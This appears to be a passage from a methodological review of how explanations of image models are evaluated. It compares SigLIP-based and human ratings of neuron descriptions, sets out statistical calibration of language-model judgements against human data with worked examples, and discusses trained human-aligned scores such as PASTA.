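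The main study compared five methods of writing descriptions, using 100 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The table gives the average correlation between the neurons' activity and the concepts in their descriptions. "People" means ratings combined without SigLIP's prior, although SigLIP still helped choose the pictures.

| Method | ResNet: SigLIP | ResNet: both | ResNet: people | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: both | ViT: people |
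|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

The automated and combined scores ranked the methods in the same order for ViT and in nearly the same order for ResNet, but some agreement was inevitable because SigLIP contributed to both sets of scores. Comparing the automated scores with people's ratings alone is a fairer test. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect still came first and second for both models, but the other three methods changed places, and MAIA fell from third to last for ViT. Most of the differences among those three are small enough to be due to chance.

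The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain, because the method learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels and a score based on SigLIP may favour it. For ViT, its score was 61% higher than CLIP-Dissect's when SigLIP was the evaluator, but only 9% higher when people were. Without the SigLIP prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either model.

Even this much agreement is more than most comparisons of automated scores with human results have found. SigLIP and the raters both judged whether a concept was present in a picture, and the same formula converted their judgements into scores. Automated and human evaluations are more likely to agree when they assess the same property, which they often didn't in the earlier comparisons. The agreement here means that SigLIP recognises concepts roughly as people do, but it doesn't establish that the descriptions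 help anyone.

### Simulated participants as substitutes

Predicting how people will respond to an explanation is harder for a model than recognising a lizard. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using language models as simulated participants. In substitution, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in some studies, then use the model in place of people in others. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers for part of the study and use them to correct the model's answers.

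The evidence for substituting language models for human participants is mixed. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, which covered 156 published experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

If both figures held for one model and a researcher used it to compare two explanation formats, a significant difference would be about as likely when people show none as when they show one, so she would learn almost nothing from the result. The problem may be less severe, because both figures are the highest for any model and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, a significant result from simulated participants is weak evidence of a human effect.

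Even a highly accurate model can bias an estimate when its judgements replace people's. Suppose people approve 60% of short explanations and 60% of long ones. A model matches them on every short explanation but approves 70% of the long ones, including all those that people approved. If the study has equal numbers of each, the model's judgements are 95% accurate, but using them makes long explanations appear 10 percentage points more popular. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

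A model's simulated answers can validly replace human ones only if the model did not see the study's scenarios in training and its errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. The first condition is hard to check because developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data. Checking the second requires human answers to the same questions, and a researcher who already had enough of those would not need the simulation. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept this substitution for exploratory work, such as choosing designs to test with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

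### Correcting a model's average

Statistical calibration uses a large set of items that only the model has judged and a smaller set that both the model and people have judged. To estimate the share of explanations that people would approve, the formula is

corrected share = H − λ × (M_small − M_large)

H is the share of explanations that people approved in the small set, and M_small and M_large are the shares the model approved in each set. The number λ controls how much the model's judgements count. When λ is 0, the estimate equals H.

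Suppose a model approves 80% of 2,000 explanations. On a separate random sample of 100, the judgements are:

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 61 | 17 | 78 |
| Model rejects | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

With λ equal to 1, the corrected share is 62 − (78 − 80) = 64%. This equals the model's 80% minus the 16 points by which it overestimated the share on the small set.

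The standard error comes from

(standard error)² = variance of (human − model) ÷ n + variance of model ÷ N

where n is 100 and N is 2,000. The difference between the human and model judgements is 0 for 82 explanations, −1 for 17 and +1 for one, so its average is −0.16 and its variance is 0.18 − 0.16² = 0.154. The model's own judgements in the large set have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Therefore

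standard error = √(0.154 ÷ 100 + 0.16 ÷ 2,000) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points

The estimate from the 100 human ratings alone has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the model would take about 145 human ratings, so the model's judgements improve precision as much as about 45 more human ratings would.

The gain arises because the model and people usually agree, so the gap between their judgements varies less than people's approval does. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%. The model's uncorrected estimate of 80% would have a narrower interval, 78% to 82%, but that interval probably excludes people's actual approval rate.

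Using λ = 1 isn't always best. In this example, the standard error is lowest when λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 63.4% with a standard error of 3.8 points, the precision of about 160 human ratings. The choice of λ matters more when the model is poor. If its judgements were unrelated to people's, λ = 1 would raise the standard error to 6.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. The λ that minimises the standard error would then be close to 0.

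Researchers can compare two explanation methods in the same way, by correcting each method's share separately and subtracting one from the other. With 100 human ratings per method and the same level of agreement, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 points when λ is 1. A one-tailed test with the usual 80% power could then detect a difference of about 14 points, compared with about 17 points using human ratings alone.

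### What the correction assumes

The method doesn't require the model to be accurate or unbiased, but it does depend on how researchers collect the data.

- The explanations in both sets must come from the same population. If a researcher sends people only the doubtful cases, the model's excess approval on those cases may not apply to the rest. She can deliberately include more doubtful cases if she knows each explanation's chance of selection and weights the ratings accordingly, as in the picture study.
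- The model must not have learned from the human ratings used to correct it. Adjusting the model's prompt until it matches those 100 ratings would make its errors look smaller than they are elsewhere.
- The ratings must be independent. If the same three people gave all 100 ratings, the calculation above would leave out most of the uncertainty about how other people would have rated the explanations.
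- There must be enough human ratings to estimate the model's errors. The correction is right on average in large samples, but Hullman and colleagues stress that it can't guarantee an unbiased answer from any one sample.

More elaborate methods relax some of these conditions. Hullman and colleagues describe one that works when the human sample comes from a different population, if researchers can correctly model either who was sampled or how people respond. Another estimates how the model's error varies with features of the item, such as an explanation's length, and corrects each judgement separately. This method needs enough human data to estimate the pattern without fitting noise.

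Calibration also corrects only towards the answers people gave. In the example, 64% is an estimate of the share of explanations people would approve, not the share that are faithful or understood.

### How much human effort it saves

The possible saving depends mainly on how closely the model's judgements track people's. If r is the correlation between them and λ has its best value, then

equivalent human ratings = n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))

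The correlation in the example is 0.63. Even with an unlimited number of model judgements, the 100 human ratings could never be worth more than about 165. The limits for other correlations are:

| Correlation with human ratings | Most that 100 human ratings can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Results from real studies have been near the bottom of this range. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predictions from a language model. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. This implies a correlation of about 0.35. In two social surveys with 100 human responses each, the gain was up to 14%.

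They give three reasons for these small gains. Current models don't predict people very well, some correction methods use the data inefficiently, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Better models and methods can't remove this last limit.

Calibration may save more human effort when judges mostly agree, as they often do when labelling text or images. It therefore seems more promising for checking whether a description fits an example than for estimating whether an explanation improves someone's decisions.

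Hullman and colleagues themselves also raise a practical objection. Once researchers have collected enough human data to correct the model reliably, they may already have enough to answer their question without the model. A gain of 13% will rarely change the conclusion. The gain is most worthwhile when each human response is expensive and precision is important, as in a study with medical specialists.

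### Scores trained on human ratings

A model trained on human ratings can score new explanations without new human data. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, whose conference version appeared in 2026, presents PASTA, the largest example for image explanations. Its dataset covers about 21,100 explanations made by 20 methods. Five people rated each explanation on six questions, giving 633,000 ratings. An existing vision-language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network learns to predict the ratings from those numbers.

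The researchers tested PASTA on images and explanation methods it hadn't seen in training. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the raters' most common answer on whether an explanation matched how they would explain the image themselves. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.25 for PASTA's two best versions. Individual raters' answers correlated with the most common answer at 0.84 and 0.72 on these two questions, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common one. Even so, PASTA is far from able to replace a rater, especially on ease of understanding.

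The researchers then used PASTA to choose explanations, with the version trained on the question "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" That question is close to a definition of plausibility, and the preprint reports only a weak correlation between the human ratings and a measure of faithfulness.

One experiment shows what can happen when an explanation method tries to maximise such a score. The researchers modified RISE, which makes a heatmap by hiding random parts of an image and recording the model's output. They mixed PASTA's score into the way RISE weights the hidden parts:

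weight = w × PASTA score + (1 − w) × model's probability for the class

For one photograph of a room, the results were:

| w | PASTA score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |

The explanation's faithfulness score fell by two-thirds as its score from the simulated rater rose. For a second image, PASTA's score rose from 2.82 to 3.15 while faithfulness barely changed. Two images can't show how common the problem is, but some loss is expected because the weights don't depend on the model's output when w is 1.

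Using PASTA to choose among existing explanations seems safer. Selecting the highest-scoring method for each image gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. Each candidate came from a method designed to explain the model, which limited how far the choice could favour appearance over accuracy. Both values are low, though, so the result is not evidence that the chosen explanations were faithful.

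A trained score also reflects the people who supplied the ratings. PASTA's 24 raters, all based in India and aged between 19 and 37, judged explanations for everyday photographs and pictures of monuments. The score may not predict what a radiologist would think of a heatmap on a scan. One question asked whether people of any age, country or culture could understand the explanation, but only those 24 people answered it. Collecting more ratings from them would give a more precise estimate of their own views, but wouldn't show whether other people share them.

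Asking people a question with a correct answer reduces the risk of rewarding explanations just for being plausible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 responses from a task in which people studied the images that activated a part of a model most and least, then judged which new images would activate it strongly. The responses cover 767 parts of nine models and include people's choices, confidence and reaction times. The researchers wanted others to use the data to develop automated measures. In their own first attempts, they found no meaningful relationship between how well people did and either how concentrated or how sparse a part's activity was.

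*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced a score that needs no human evaluations. The score correlates well with the existing human results and reproduces the earlier ranking of the models. Here the human responses are used to check the score. There is better evidence than for PASTA that it measures something people can do, though only for strongly activating images.

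Researchers who need results for a particular group of users can calibrate a trained score against that group's ratings. They would apply the score to a large set of explanations, then have the intended users rate a random sample of them. If the score's correlation with those ratings were 0.5, like PASTA's on its best questions, combining the score with 100 new ratings would be at most as precise as using 133 new ratings alone. The gain would be modest, but the estimate would describe the intended users rather than the people whose ratings trained the score.
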